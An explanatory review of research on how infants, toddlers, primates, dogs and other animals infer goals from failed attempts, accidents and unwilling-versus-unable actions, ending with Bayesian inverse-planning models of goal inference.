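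Huang later found a larger role for the adult in *Outcome-Based Observational Learning in Human Infants* (2012), which tested 17-month-olds in groups of twenty and used a curtain to hide the target acts. With the loop and the stick, infants who saw the start and end states together with the adult's hands in position did as well as those who saw the whole act. Infants who saw the same states without the hands did significantly worse, and no better than those who saw only the end state. But the hands made no significant difference with a new sliding toy or with a dumbbell altered so its halves stayed connected. Huang concluded that infants use an adult's posture to work out a goal when the objects make the possible act clear enough, and that researchers may not need to separate learning about objects from inferring goals. None of these infants saw a failed attempt, but the result weakens the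 2002 argument that seeing the objects before and after is enough.

An experiment with a rake more cleanly separates information about the adult's goal from information about the objects. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool...*, 16-month-olds watched an adult use the rake to pull in a toy car. One group first saw her reach for the car and fail, and heard her say "I can't get it". The editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions* reports that infants who had seen what the adult wanted were more likely to learn to use the rake. Her failed reach didn't show how a rake works, so affordance learning can't easily explain the benefit. But it may have drawn attention to the car, and each group had only 14 infants.

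### Goals without minds

The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra propose that infants do infer goals but need not think about minds to do so. They call this the teleological stance, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Wik (2021) explains in *Teleological Stance* that the infant relates three things: an action, the state it leads to, and the physical constraints on the actor. The infant also assumes that the actor takes an efficient route to the goal, given those constraints. The goal is a state of the world, such as beads in a cylinder, and the infant doesn't have to suppose that anyone is picturing it.

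In the original 1995 experiment, 12-month-olds watched an animated ball jump over a barrier to reach a larger ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the ball repeated its jump than when it took a new, straight path, although infants usually look longer at whatever is new. Gergely and his colleagues inferred that the jump surprised the infants because it was no longer necessary. Infants who had first seen the ball jump when the barrier was not in its way looked equally long at both paths.

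An infant who knows two of the three elements can sometimes work out the third. In a later experiment, a screen hid the space beneath the jumping ball. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump when removing the screen revealed no obstacle, as if they had assumed there was one. They could also infer a likely goal without seeing the ball reach it, but nine-month-olds made neither inference.

A failed attempt also doesn't show its goal, but a toddler could infer it from the movement. Lifting beads above the rim of a cylinder is a sensible way to get them inside but a roundabout way to get them onto the table. This explanation fits the more cautious of the two readings that Meltzoff left open, that toddlers understand goals but not intentions. It also offers another way to explain the results of Huang and Charman's film. If infants can infer a goal from the path of an animated ball, they may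 also infer one from a stick that repeatedly heads for a button, even when the person has been erased from the film.

Failed attempts are hard to explain this way because they are not efficient. When the ball jumped for no reason, infants seemed to form no expectation about what it would do next. An adult who drops the beads outside the cylinder three times has not taken an efficient route to anything either, so under a strict assumption of efficiency, neither the cylinder nor the table makes sense as the goal. A toddler reasoning this way would still need an error model that allows for well-chosen actions that are badly carried out.

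Gergely and his colleagues also applied their teleological account to copying. In a 2002 experiment, 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead, and they were more likely to copy this if her hands had been free. On the teleological reading, an adult with busy hands has a good reason to use her head, but an infant with free hands does not. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) reports the same difference, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But when the procedure included a familiarization phase, 11 of 15 infants copied it even though her hands were occupied. The sight of the occupied hands may have distracted the infants in the original version, so here, as with the beads, attention is a possible alternative to reasoning as an explanation.

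Wik pooled the looking-time experiments on efficiency from 15 papers, with 1,020 infants in total. On average, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by 0.43 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The results also showed signs of publication bias (experiments with positive results being more likely to be published), so the true effect may be smaller.

*Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), which tested a different finding in 37 laboratories, reported that 49.34% of babies preferred the helper, about the rate expected by chance. This result is a reason for caution about small samples, but it is not direct evidence against the work on failed attempts, which uses older children and measures a different response.

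Several laboratories have found that toddlers complete failed acts, although the rate varies. Toddlers performed 80% of the target acts after failed attempts in Meltzoff's experiment, 72% in Bellagamba and Tomasello's, and 54% and 44% in the two by Huang and colleagues, who suggest that their stricter scoring put some near misses in other categories. It is harder to establish why toddlers do this, because the competing explanations often predict similar scores, and groups of ten are too small to detect small differences.

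## How toddlers tell accidents from intended actions

Meltzoff's experimenter gave no sign that he had failed. In everyday life, people who slip up often say "oops" or sound annoyed, and an observer can infer from this that they didn't mean to do it. Such an accident is a little different from a failed attempt. Someone who drops beads beside a cylinder was trying to do something with them, whereas someone who knocks a lever by accident wasn't trying to move it.

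### Two actions and one result

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- through 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, tested whether infants copy accidental actions. Twenty infants aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult perform two actions on an object, followed by an interesting result. The adult said "There!" after an intended action and "Woops!" after an accidental one. When given a turn to produce the result, the infants copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, describe how other researchers adapted the contrast for apes, which choose between a box that a person has marked on purpose and one marked by accident.

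Sakkalou (2007), in *Fourteen- to 18-Month-Olds Infer Intentions From Intonation*, repeated the experiment with 22 infants. Each toy was a wooden box with two movable parts, such as one to roll and one to lift. About a second after the second action, a puppet danced in a window. The experimenter moved the puppet from behind with her other hand, so neither action actually made it dance.

Each infant played with four toys. The accident came first on two and the intended action came first on the other two. Sakkalou also varied which movement was the accident, so rolling was deliberate for some infants and accidental for others. The infants saw each toy demonstrated twice and had a turn after each demonstration. They copied the intended action on 67.7% of their turns and the accidental one on 48.4%. Both figures include turns on which they did both.

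Unlike the failed-attempt test, this design separates the adult's intention from the outcome. In the failed-attempt test, the act the adult intended was also the obvious thing to do with the objects, so Huang and colleagues could argue that toddlers were learning from the objects. With Sakkalou's boxes, the adult completed both the intended and the accidental action, and the same puppet followed each. An infant who only wanted to see the puppet again had no reason to prefer the intended action, and one who copied whatever came just before the puppet would have copied the accident half the time. The preference must therefore have come from something in the adult's behaviour.

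The task is easier than the failed-attempt test in one way, because the infant sees the whole intended action. An infant can pass by telling the intended action from the accidental one, without inferring the goal of an unfinished action.

Trial-and-error learning could have inflated the scores, because on the infants' own turns the experimenter made the puppet appear only if they performed the intended action. Sakkalou checked for this in a later version of the experiment by looking at the first turn alone. Among infants older than about 16 months, 63% performed only the intended action on that turn, which they could not have learned from the puppet, and 15% performed only the accidental one. The younger infants showed no significant preference on their first turn.

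### Word, tone, face or movement

An infant who hears "Whoops!" might recognise the word or just the tone of voice. To separate these, Sakkalou replaced the English words with two Greek ones, "Ochi" and "Nato", which meant nothing to the infants. The experimenter used a falling, satisfied tone after intended actions and a rising, surprised tone after accidents. Half the infants heard "Nato" after intended actions, and the other half heard it after accidents.

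The table shows how often infants copied each action in this and Sakkalou's other imitation experiments.

| Version | Infants | Copied intended action (% of turns) | Copied accidental action (% of turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words, live | 22, aged 14–18 months | 67.7 | 48.4 |
| Greek words, live | 41, aged 14–18 months | 75.4 | 47.6 |
| Greek words, on video | 20, aged 16–18 months | 79.1 | 52.7 |
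| Greek words, on video | 20, aged 13–14 months | 71.3 | 55.6 |
| Two equally positive tones, on video | 19, aged 17–18 months | 72.1 | 69.3 |

The difference between intended and accidental actions was statistically significant in every version except the last. Infants did no worse with the Greek words than with the English ones, so they didn't need to know the words. No experiment used "There!" and "Whoops!" in a flat voice, which would have tested whether the words are enough without the tone.

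The experimenter's face and hands do not seem to have shown which actions were accidents. In the live versions, she tried to keep a pleasant, neutral expression. Sakkalou asked someone to watch some of the recordings without sound and judge which actions were accidents. This person was right 58% of the time for the English version and 48% for the Greek one, where guessing would give 50%. The video versions are a stronger test because they showed only an arm and a hand, which moved in the same neutral way for both kinds of action. Infants of 16 to 18 months still copied the intended action more often. Outside these experiments, faces and movements may well help infants recognise real accidents.

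Sakkalou and her supervisor, Merideth Gattis, published the live experiments in 2012 with a larger sample. According to Medical Xpress' *English or Greek, toddlers watch the tone* (2012), they tested 84 infants across the English and Greek versions and found the same preference in both.

The ability seems to develop between 14 and 16 months. *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation* (Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues, 2013) reports that both the 2012 experiments and earlier work by Olineck and Poulin-Dubois (2005) found a preference for copying intended actions in infants aged 14 to 18 months, but a weaker one before 16 months. In the 2013 study's own test, 37 infants aged 14 months copied an average of 5.41 intended actions and 5.05 accidental ones in eight turns, which was not a significant difference. The youngest infants in the video experiment showed a barely significant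 preference (p = .046), but it was no longer significant when Sakkalou counted only the turns on which they performed a single action.

### Whether "whoops" just puts infants off

Carpenter and her colleagues took their result as a sign that infants understand something about other people's intentions. A simpler explanation is that "Whoops!" sounds unpleasant and makes infants less keen to copy the action before it. "There!" might also make an action more attractive. An infant could then choose correctly by following the adult's mood, without thinking about what the adult meant to do.

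Sakkalou tested this explanation with the two tones in the last row of the table. Twenty adults had rated recordings of the Greek words for how positive they sounded and whether they sounded intentional or accidental. She picked two recordings that the adults found equally positive, one with the rising and falling intonation used for intended actions and one with the rising intonation used for accidents. Infants copied both actions about equally often, as the simpler explanation predicts.

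Both recordings used the same word, "Nato". Sakkalou points to evidence that infants begin relying more on words and less on tone at around 16 months, so 18-month-olds who heard the same word twice may have concluded that the two actions were equally good. The experiment needs to be repeated with two different words before it can provide strong evidence for either side.

Sakkalou and colleagues looked for evidence in a different task that the same 37 infants had done at 13 months. An adult made a toy animal hop along a board and put it in a little house, on a tower or on a bare patch of board. She made the same movements each time and never signalled an accident. An infant who follows the adult's goal should put the animal in the house or on the tower when one is present, and copy the hopping when neither is, since hopping then seems to be the point.

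Infants who did this at 13 months were more likely to favour intended actions over accidents at 14 months (r = .46). A dislike of unpleasant voices can't easily explain this correlation, because the first task had no unpleasant voice. Sakkalou and colleagues concluded that both tasks draw on a general ability to interpret behaviour in terms of mental states.

The correlation is less persuasive than it looks. Ten of the thirteen infants with low scores on the animal task copied nothing, so the analysis partly compared infants who joined in with infants who did not. Sakkalou and colleagues found that the higher-scoring infants had not watched the demonstrations more, but an infant can watch attentively and still be too shy to play.

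Olineck and Poulin-Dubois similarly compared the "whoops" task with Meltzoff's failed-attempt test. They found no relation between 14-month-olds' scores on the two, and suggested that the tasks require different skills because only one includes vocal signals. Sakkalou and colleagues suggest instead that completing a failed act may depend on learning about outcomes, as Huang and colleagues argued. But many infants are only beginning to manage either task at 14 months, which makes a relation hard to detect.

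The "whoops" results may still have a simpler explanation, which is that the word puts toddlers off copying an action. That explanation would not account for the failed-attempt results, even if Meltzoff's experimenter had said "whoops" after each miss, because a toddler put off copying the misses would still have to work out what the target act was.

### Learning from a mistake with a tool

The infants could leave out an accident with one of the boxes because they couldn't learn anything about the puppet from it. A mistake is more useful when it shows why a method doesn't work. Want and Harris (2001), in *Learning from other people's mistakes*, tested whether two- and three-year-olds could learn from such a mistake.

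The task used a clear tube with a reward inside and a stick for pushing it out. A hole in the floor of the tube led to a closed compartment, the trap. If the child pushed from the end nearer the reward, the reward slid into the trap and was lost. Pushing from the other end moved it away from the trap and out of the tube.

*Learning From Others' Mistakes?* (Horner and Whiten, 2007) describes the three demonstrations that Want and Harris used. Some children saw an adult use a stick to push a reward out of a tube correctly. Others saw the adult push the reward into a trap, then push it out on a second try. A control group saw the adult move the stick above the tube without putting it in. Over the next ten trials, three-year-olds who had seen the mistake and the correction did better than those who had seen only the correct method.

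The mistake may have helped because a correct demonstration leaves a lot unexplained. A child who sees the stick go in on the left and the reward come out on the right could conclude that the left end is always the correct one. Seeing the reward fall into the trap shows that the choice of end matters, because the wrong one loses the reward. Since the tube has only two ends, ruling one out also identifies the other, so treating the mistake as something to avoid is far more useful here than it was with Meltzoff's loop.

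Horner and Whiten did not find the same benefit when they gave a version of the task to thirty children aged three and four. Children who had seen only correct demonstrations got the reward on a median of 50% of trials, and those who had also seen mistakes got it on 55%. Neither group did significantly better than chance.

A change to the apparatus may explain the different results. Want and Harris turned the tube around after every trial, so a child could succeed just by switching ends each time. Horner and Whiten put the trap in the middle and placed the reward on either side of it in a random order, so switching ends each time was useless. In Want and Harris's study, an adult who made a mistake and then corrected it also showed the child how to switch ends, so the three-year-olds may have picked up that habit without understanding the trap.

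Hearing that an action had failed did not teach every child how to avoid the failure. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator said "uhh ooh!" whenever she trapped the reward and "yay!" whenever she got it out. Four of the twenty children who saw her use the stick in the tube still put it into the left end on every trial, as she had done in her first correct demonstration. This worked when the reward was on the correct side. To do better, they needed to notice that the correct end depended on where the reward was relative to the trap.

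Nine children aged five and six had no such trouble, with a median success rate of 90% whichever demonstration they had seen, including the one in which the stick never entered the tube. They could apparently work out the trap for themselves, so seeing someone else's mistake helped them little. Seeing a mistake should be most useful when a child knows enough to understand why it happened but not enough to avoid it without the demonstration, a stage that may be fairly short for any given task.

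The period probably comes earlier when the options are simpler. Horner and Whiten found that chimpanzees didn't benefit from seeing mistakes either, although only six chimpanzees saw the stick used in the tube. But Horner and Whiten cite a 2005 experiment by Call, Carpenter and Tomasello in which chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee try one of two methods of opening a food container and fail. The observers were then more likely to try the other method. They could do this without knowing why the first method had failed.

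A child also has to know what an adult is trying to achieve to recognize the adult's mistake. A reward stuck in a tube makes the goal fairly obvious to a three-year-old, but younger children may need more help. In the rake experiment in *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn*, 16-month-olds got that help from seeing the adult reach for a toy car and fail to get it. In one control group, a hidden magnet made the car move by itself before the demonstration, and in another, the adult stretched her arm toward an empty spot. Neither group learned as much as the infants who had seen her reach for the car, which makes it less likely that the reach helped just by drawing attention to the car or by repeating an arm movement.

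Her failed reach showed the infants that she wanted the car and that her hand alone could not get it. The researchers attribute the benefit to the first piece of information, which would mean the infants inferred her goal. The second may also have helped by ruling out reaching by hand, which infants of this age usually try before they think of using the rake.

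## Telling an unwilling person from an unable one

In the unwilling-unable test, a person fails to hand over something the observer wants, whereas the adult who reached for the toy car was trying to get something for herself. A chimpanzee, for example, watches someone bring a piece of fruit to a hole in a panel, but the fruit never comes through. Waiting makes sense if the person fumbled, because the fruit may arrive on the next try, but there is little point if the person is teasing.

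The experimenter starts by handing over food or toys several times, so that the subject expects more. On some later trials, the experimenter either keeps the item on purpose or tries to pass it over and fails. The subject gets nothing either way, and the experimenter keeps the movements as similar as possible. If the subject behaves differently in the two cases, it must be responding to something other than the outcome. The subject doesn't have to copy an action, so the test suits young infants and animals without hands.

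### Chimpanzees and a piece of fruit

Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, gave the test to 12 zoo chimpanzees. According to Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, the unwilling experimenter stared at the food in front of him, ate it himself, or teased the chimpanzee with it. Each of these conditions had two counterparts in which he was unable to give the food, but the food moved in much the same way and he looked in the same places. In the clumsy counterpart of teasing, he dropped the food on the way and it rolled back to him. In the blocked one, he tried to force it through a hole that was too small.

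This design separates appearance from motive. Teasing looks more like dropping the food than like eating it, so a chimpanzee that went by appearance should react to teasing much as it does to dropping, while one that went by the experimenter's motive should react much as it does to eating.

Overall, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours, such as begging, when the experimenter was unwilling rather than unable, and they left the testing station earlier. Tomasello summarises this as impatience with all the unwilling actions and patience with all the unable ones, but the separate comparisons are less consistent. In *Unwilling or unable?*, Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) report that the chimpanzees begged and made demands more often when teased than when the hole was blocked, but not significantly more often than after clumsy drops. They left sooner when teased than after clumsy drops,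 but not significantly sooner than when the hole was blocked. With 12 animals, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

To check whether the chimpanzees were simply frustrated at seeing food they couldn't reach, the experimenter sometimes put the food down and left. Canteloup and Meunier report that the chimpanzees then produced fewer behaviours and left earlier than when he stayed. Their begging was therefore at least partly aimed at him, though this doesn't show whether they knew why he was withholding the food.

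### Infants and a toy

*Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) adapted the test for infants by having a woman hand them toys. Sometimes she teased the infant with a toy or played with it herself, and sometimes she accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, reaching more and looking away more. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two situations apart. Behne and her colleagues concluded that infants begin to understand goal-directed action at around nine months.

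The lower age limit is uncertain here, as it is for failed reaches. Canteloup and Meunier count a 2010 experiment by Marsh and colleagues among the positive results. That team reported that six-month-olds could also tell goals apart when the actions were similar. Infants of that age might notice a difference without showing the signs of impatience that Behne and her colleagues measured.

Infants can tell an unwilling person from an unable one at nine months, well before toddlers start to complete other people's failed acts at 12 to 15 months. The unwilling-unable test is less demanding because the infant already knows what result is missing, which is getting the toy, and only has to judge why. In Meltzoff's test, the child has to work out a result that nobody has shown them and then produce it.

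Older children also respond differently to unwilling and unable play partners. *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos* (MacLean and Hare, 2013) describes a 2012 experiment by Warneken and colleagues in which an adult broke off a joint activity. The children were more likely to try to get the adult to rejoin if the adult had been unable, rather than unwilling, to continue.

### From capuchins to dogs

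Researchers have since given versions of the test to monkeys, parrots, horses and dogs. The latest appear to be the 2023 dog experiments by Völter and colleagues. The table leaves out the infant experiments and shows which kinds of inability each of the others compared with teasing.

| Subjects | Number | Kinds of inability | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees (2004) | 12 | clumsy, blocked | left sooner when teased than after clumsy drops; begged more than when blocked |
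| Capuchin monkeys (2009) | 6 | clumsy, blocked | left sooner when teased than after clumsy drops |
| African grey parrots (2010) | 3 | blocked | reacted differently to the two conditions |
| Tonkean macaques (2017) | 15 | blocked | grabbed more and begged less when teased |
| Horses (2020) | 21 | clumsy, blocked | looked away more when teased than after clumsy drops |
| Dogs (2021) | 51 | clumsy, blocked | took longer to go and get the food when teased |
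| Dogs (2023) | 48, then another 48 | clumsy, blocked (first group only) | stayed away longer when teased than after clumsy drops; sat or lay down more |

Every species responded differently to teasing than to at least one kind of inability, but the differences were not always in the same direction. Chimpanzees begged more from an unwilling person, while macaques begged less. Infants and horses looked away more when teased, while macaques looked away less. Each of these reactions may make sense for that species. But if any difference counts as a success, a species can pass by noticing that two situations differ, without understanding one as unwillingness and the other as inability.

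The macaque results show how hard the reactions are to interpret. Canteloup and Meunier's experimenter moved a raisin back and forth in front of a feeding hole, which was open when she was teasing and covered by a clear shutter when she was unable to give the raisin. The macaques spent 35% of the time trying to grab the raisin when she was teasing and 14% when she was unable. They begged by reaching through a separate slot, and made an average of 1.57 begging gestures per trial when she was teasing and 2.43 when she was unable.

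Canteloup and Meunier point out that the experimenter's hand and eye movements were the same in both conditions, so the macaques could not have been responding to differences in those movements. But an open hole gives a monkey reason to grab whatever the person intends, and a monkey that is grabbing has less opportunity to beg. The macaques stayed in their seats more than 95% of the time in every condition, so how soon they left was not informative, unlike in chimpanzees and capuchins.

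The macaque evidence also became weaker after publication. Canteloup and Meunier originally reported that the monkeys threatened an unwilling experimenter more, and yawned and scratched more with an unable one. They used this contrast to argue that the macaques weren't just frustrated. In their statistical *Correction* (2019), they reported that only four of the fifteen monkeys had made any threats, too few to analyse, and that the difference in yawning and scratching between conditions was not significant. The results for grabbing and begging still stand.

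### Dogs that can walk around the barrier

In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (2021), Schünemann, Keller and colleagues changed the test by letting dogs fetch the food. A transparent partition separated each dog from the experimenter, who passed rewards through a gap, and the dog had already learned that it could walk around the end. When a reward didn't reach the dog, it ended up on the floor on the experimenter's side. The researchers expected dogs to hesitate if she had kept the food on purpose, and to fetch it sooner if she had meant to give it to them.

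Dogs waited significantly longer in the teasing condition than in either unable condition, clumsy or blocked. To allow for differences between fast and slow dogs, Schünemann and colleagues divided each dog's waiting time in one condition by its total across all three. On average, dogs spent 43% of their total waiting time in the teasing condition, 32% in the clumsy one and 25% in the blocked one. The effect was large (R² = .61).

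The experimenter also said "ha-ha!" when she teased, "oops!" when she dropped the food and "oh!" when the partition blocked her. The dogs may have been responding to her tone of voice, as the infants did with Sakkalou's Greek words. Pet dogs also often get to eat dropped food. In the blocked condition, twelve dogs walked around the partition as soon as an assistant closed the gap, and the experimenters then repeated the familiarization with them. Those dogs had just practised walking around, which could help explain why waiting times were shortest in that condition.

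Völter and colleagues removed several of these clues. Their experimenter wore a mask, kept a neutral expression and said nothing during test trials. The dogs could not reach her or the food, which rolled back to her down a ramp if she dropped it. Each of the first 48 dogs had four 30-second trials in each condition. Eight cameras filmed the dogs, and machine-learning software tracked the snout, head, and base and tip of the tail in three dimensions, which helped guard against bias from people scoring the videos.

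As Völter and colleagues had predicted, the dogs spent more time away from the experimenter when she teased them than when she dropped the food. They also looked away more and sat or lay down more. Tracking data showed that they explored more of the room and were more likely to visit their owners. When she dropped the food, their tails pointed further to the right, which earlier studies had linked to things dogs want to approach.

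The blocked condition did not fit this pattern, because the dogs stayed away from the feeding hole even longer when it was blocked than when the experimenter teased them. They spent some of this time at the side of her enclosure, where food could pass through the wire mesh. Perhaps they were looking for another way to get food from a willing person, or wanted to smell the food better.

In a second experiment, Völter and colleagues had one woman tease the dogs and another drop the food, and made the two movements more alike. A new group of 48 dogs again stayed away longer and sat or lay down more when teased. The women then stood side by side, and the dogs could approach either. Of the 47 dogs that approached someone, 47% went to the clumsy woman first. When the women pointed to different bowls, the dogs chose the clumsy woman's bowl 46% of the time. Neither percentage differed significantly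 from chance.

A dog that thought one woman was unwilling to feed it might avoid her afterwards. But both women had fed each dog many times between the test trials, so the dogs had little reason to think either was generally mean with food. Still, the result suggests that whatever the dogs noticed about the teasing did not turn into a lasting opinion of the person.

### Movement, barriers and past experience

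A subject could pass the unwilling-unable test without considering what the person wants. Snatching food away and dropping it involve different hand movements, and animals that live with people may have learned what usually follows each one. A pet dog, for example, often gets to eat food that someone drops, but may not be allowed to have food that someone pulls away.

The blocked condition controls for movement, because the hand moves much as it does in teasing, but it adds a visible barrier. The clumsy condition has no barrier, but the movement is different. An animal that responded only to the person's movements should treat teasing and blocked trials alike, while one that responded only to barriers should treat teasing and clumsy trials alike. Neither rule can explain why an animal would, on some measure, respond differently to teasing than to both other conditions.

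The chimpanzees' begging and leaving did not separate the unwilling condition from every unable one. The dogs' waiting times in Schünemann and colleagues' study did, but the experimenter's exclamations also differed between conditions and could have guided the dogs. Völter and colleagues' study had no exclamations, and its dogs still sat or lay down more when teased than in either unable condition. However, people often train a dog to sit by holding food just out of reach until it does. A dog trained this way would sit when teased, whatever it thought the person wanted.

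Waiting time is also an imperfect measure of how an animal judges a person's willingness. If the hole is blocked, even a generous person can't deliver the food, so leaving makes sense. Horses, like dogs, left sooner when the hole was blocked than after clumsy drops, and the chimpanzee and capuchin results were in the same direction. Patience therefore seems to depend on the chance of getting food, which an animal might estimate from past feedings without thinking about motives.

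The capuchin experiment included a better control for the movement of the food. Canteloup and Meunier report that capuchins distinguished the actions when a person performed them but not when inanimate rods did, so the food's movement alone was not enough for them to tell the actions apart. But this control has the same weakness as Meltzoff's machine. The monkeys had probably seen human hands offer and withhold food many times, and they may have had no particular expectations about rods.

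A later experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues, which Tomasello describes, made the person's final movements identical for both groups of apes. Apes from all four great ape species watched a human twirl a piece of metal on top of a box of food. Some had seen him handle locks and latches on other boxes, open the boxes and give the apes the food inside. Others had seen him handle the locks and latches without opening the boxes, and then give them food from his pocket. The apes tended to wait longer if he had opened the earlier boxes, as if they thought he was trying to open this one.

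This rules out any explanation based on the movement the apes were watching, but they may have been responding to what they had just learned. An ape that had received food from opened boxes had a good reason to wait by a box, while one that had received food from a pocket did not. Canteloup and Meunier also cite a 2016 experiment by Drayton, Varman and Santos, which found that capuchins had limited ability to infer goals from context, so the ability may not extend to monkeys.

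In another experiment with identical movements, a human who had been feeding chimpanzees stood up and turned toward a second bucket of food. The chimpanzees usually hurried to the bucket to get there first. But they stayed where they were for longer if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from that direction, or if someone had thrown the human a clipboard that landed short. Their past experience of getting food from a bucket doesn't explain this difference, because the bucket was there every time. The noise or the clipboard might have distracted them, but they also behaved as one would expect if they had worked out why the human was getting up.

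Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, accept that a learned rule could explain almost any one of these experiments. They argue that explaining all of them would require a different rule for each, often with no evidence that the chimpanzees had the experience needed to learn it. They add that applying the same objection consistently would mean denying that human infants understand goals.

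Sceptics could accept that last point and be equally cautious about infants. Völter and colleagues say that explanations ranging from learned associations to some understanding of intentions apply to every species in the test, including humans. The argument from variety is also stronger for chimpanzees, which have taken part in many different experiments, than for horses or parrots. Schünemann and colleagues suggest testing wolves, as well as dogs that have had little contact with people. Such tests would address past experience more directly than further changes to the experimenter's movements would.

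### Apes shown a failed attempt

The first experiment on whether a chimpanzee understands other minds, by Premack and Woodruff in 1978, already required the animal to infer a result it had not seen. A language-trained chimpanzee saw pictures of people struggling with problems, such as a shuttered door, and chose among pictures of possible solutions, such as a key. She did reasonably well, but Tomasello notes that she was only one animal and may just have associated keys with doors.

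In 2005, Call, Carpenter and Tomasello ran an experiment closer to Meltzoff's test, in which chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee fail to open a food container. Some chimpanzees saw the whole action, some saw the movements without the result, and some saw only the opened container. Two-year-old children did the same task. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced the result in their own way (emulation), while the children often copied the actions.

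After seeing one method fail, the chimpanzees took it as a method to avoid and switched to the other. As in Want and Harris's tube task, ruling out one of two options was enough, because the chimpanzees already knew that they wanted the food.

Chimpanzees raised by people have done better. Call and Tomasello list two studies in which they produced the target act after watching a failed attempt (Myowa-Yamakoshi and Matsuzawa, 2000; Tomasello and Carpenter, 2005), though the second tested only three young animals. Call and Tomasello argue that learned rules for predicting behaviour can't explain these results, because an observer can't use such rules to work out what to do with an object. However, the chimpanzees might have worked that out from the objects themselves, as Huang and colleagues argued for toddlers. An animal that is good at emulation is especially likely to learn from a near miss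 how two things fit together.

Call and Tomasello also think that human-raised chimpanzees are probably the only ones able to copy specific actions. If so, other chimpanzees might recognise a failed attempt but do badly in any test that requires copying. Buttelmann and colleagues avoided this problem by having apes choose between two objects instead. A human tried to open one of two plastic eggs by banging or biting it, but failed, and handled the other without interest. Apes of all four species worked out which egg held food. When they knew beforehand that both eggs were empty, they did not prefer the one the human had tried to open, so the effort alone had not made it more attractive.

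### Boxes marked on purpose or by accident

In another choice test (Call and Tomasello, 1998), chimpanzees, orangutans and two- and three-year-old children learned that a marker showed which of three boxes held a reward. The experimenter then placed the marker on one box deliberately and dropped it on another by accident. All three species chose the deliberately marked box more often.

Other studies of whether primates distinguish intentional from accidental actions have had mixed results. Povinelli and colleagues (1998) found that chimpanzees had no preference between a person who spilled their juice by accident and one who poured it on the floor on purpose. Wood and colleagues (2007) reported that chimpanzees, rhesus macaques and cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys) chose a container that a person had targeted intentionally over one marked by accident. Costes-Thiré and colleagues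 (2015) found no evidence that Tonkean macaques or tufted capuchins could use this distinction.

Tonkean macaques therefore distinguished teasing from a blocked hole, but not a deliberate mark from an accidental one. Canteloup and Meunier suggest that the marker task is harder because the monkey has to understand that the person is trying to tell it where the food is, whereas in the teasing test it only has to judge whether food is coming. They also note that the monkeys in the marker experiment had been trained beforehand, while their own monkeys had not. Training could teach a monkey to look for a marker on a box and ignore how the marker got there.

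## Computing a goal from a failed plan

Experiments with infants and animals can show that an observer responds to a failed attempt, but they seldom show how the observer worked out the goal. Someone who writes a program to infer goals has to specify every step, including how likely each kind of mistake is.

Much of this work uses a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A player moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, which may be behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up. A player who uses a key too early can put the gem they want permanently out of reach. An observer then has to infer which gem the player wanted from the failed attempt.

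### Planning in reverse

A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people understand each other's actions by reversing this process. An observer doing inverse planning estimates, for each possible goal, how likely a planner with that goal would be to take the observed actions.

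Baker and colleagues describe a maze as a Markov decision problem, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the effect and cost of each action. In their mazes, a step along a row or column costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. Standing still also costs 1, so a planner has a reason to keep moving until it reaches the goal.

A perfect planner would always take the cheapest route. Baker and colleagues instead assume that planners usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, according to a rule called the Boltzmann policy:

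P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / [sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′, g)) over every available action a′]

Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. It is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal by starting with that action. The number β sets how consistently the planner picks the best action. If one step leads to a route costing 10 and another to a route costing 12, the planner is about 55 times as likely to take the first step when β is 2, but only about 2.7 times as likely when β is 0.5.

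Multiplying these probabilities along the observed path gives the likelihood of the path for each goal. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior:

P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Baker and colleagues compared four versions of this model with the judgements of students and others from MIT's volunteer pool. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move partway through a maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely each place was to have been the goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four example routes and judged which of two new routes the same traveller would take from a different starting place. The table shows how well each version's predictions correlated with people's average ratings,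 where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| What the model assumes about the goal | Rated during the path | Rated in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, with possible stops on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the latest step led toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The version in the last row barely plans, but it did almost as well as the best version in the first experiment. It did worse mainly when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. For example, when the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another that the dot could have reached more directly through the gap.

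The fixed-goal version can explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted people's ratings best with a low β. The other versions can also explain a detour as a change of mind or a stop along the way. Any observer of a failed run must similarly decide whether a player who walks away from a gem made a mistake or no longer wants it.

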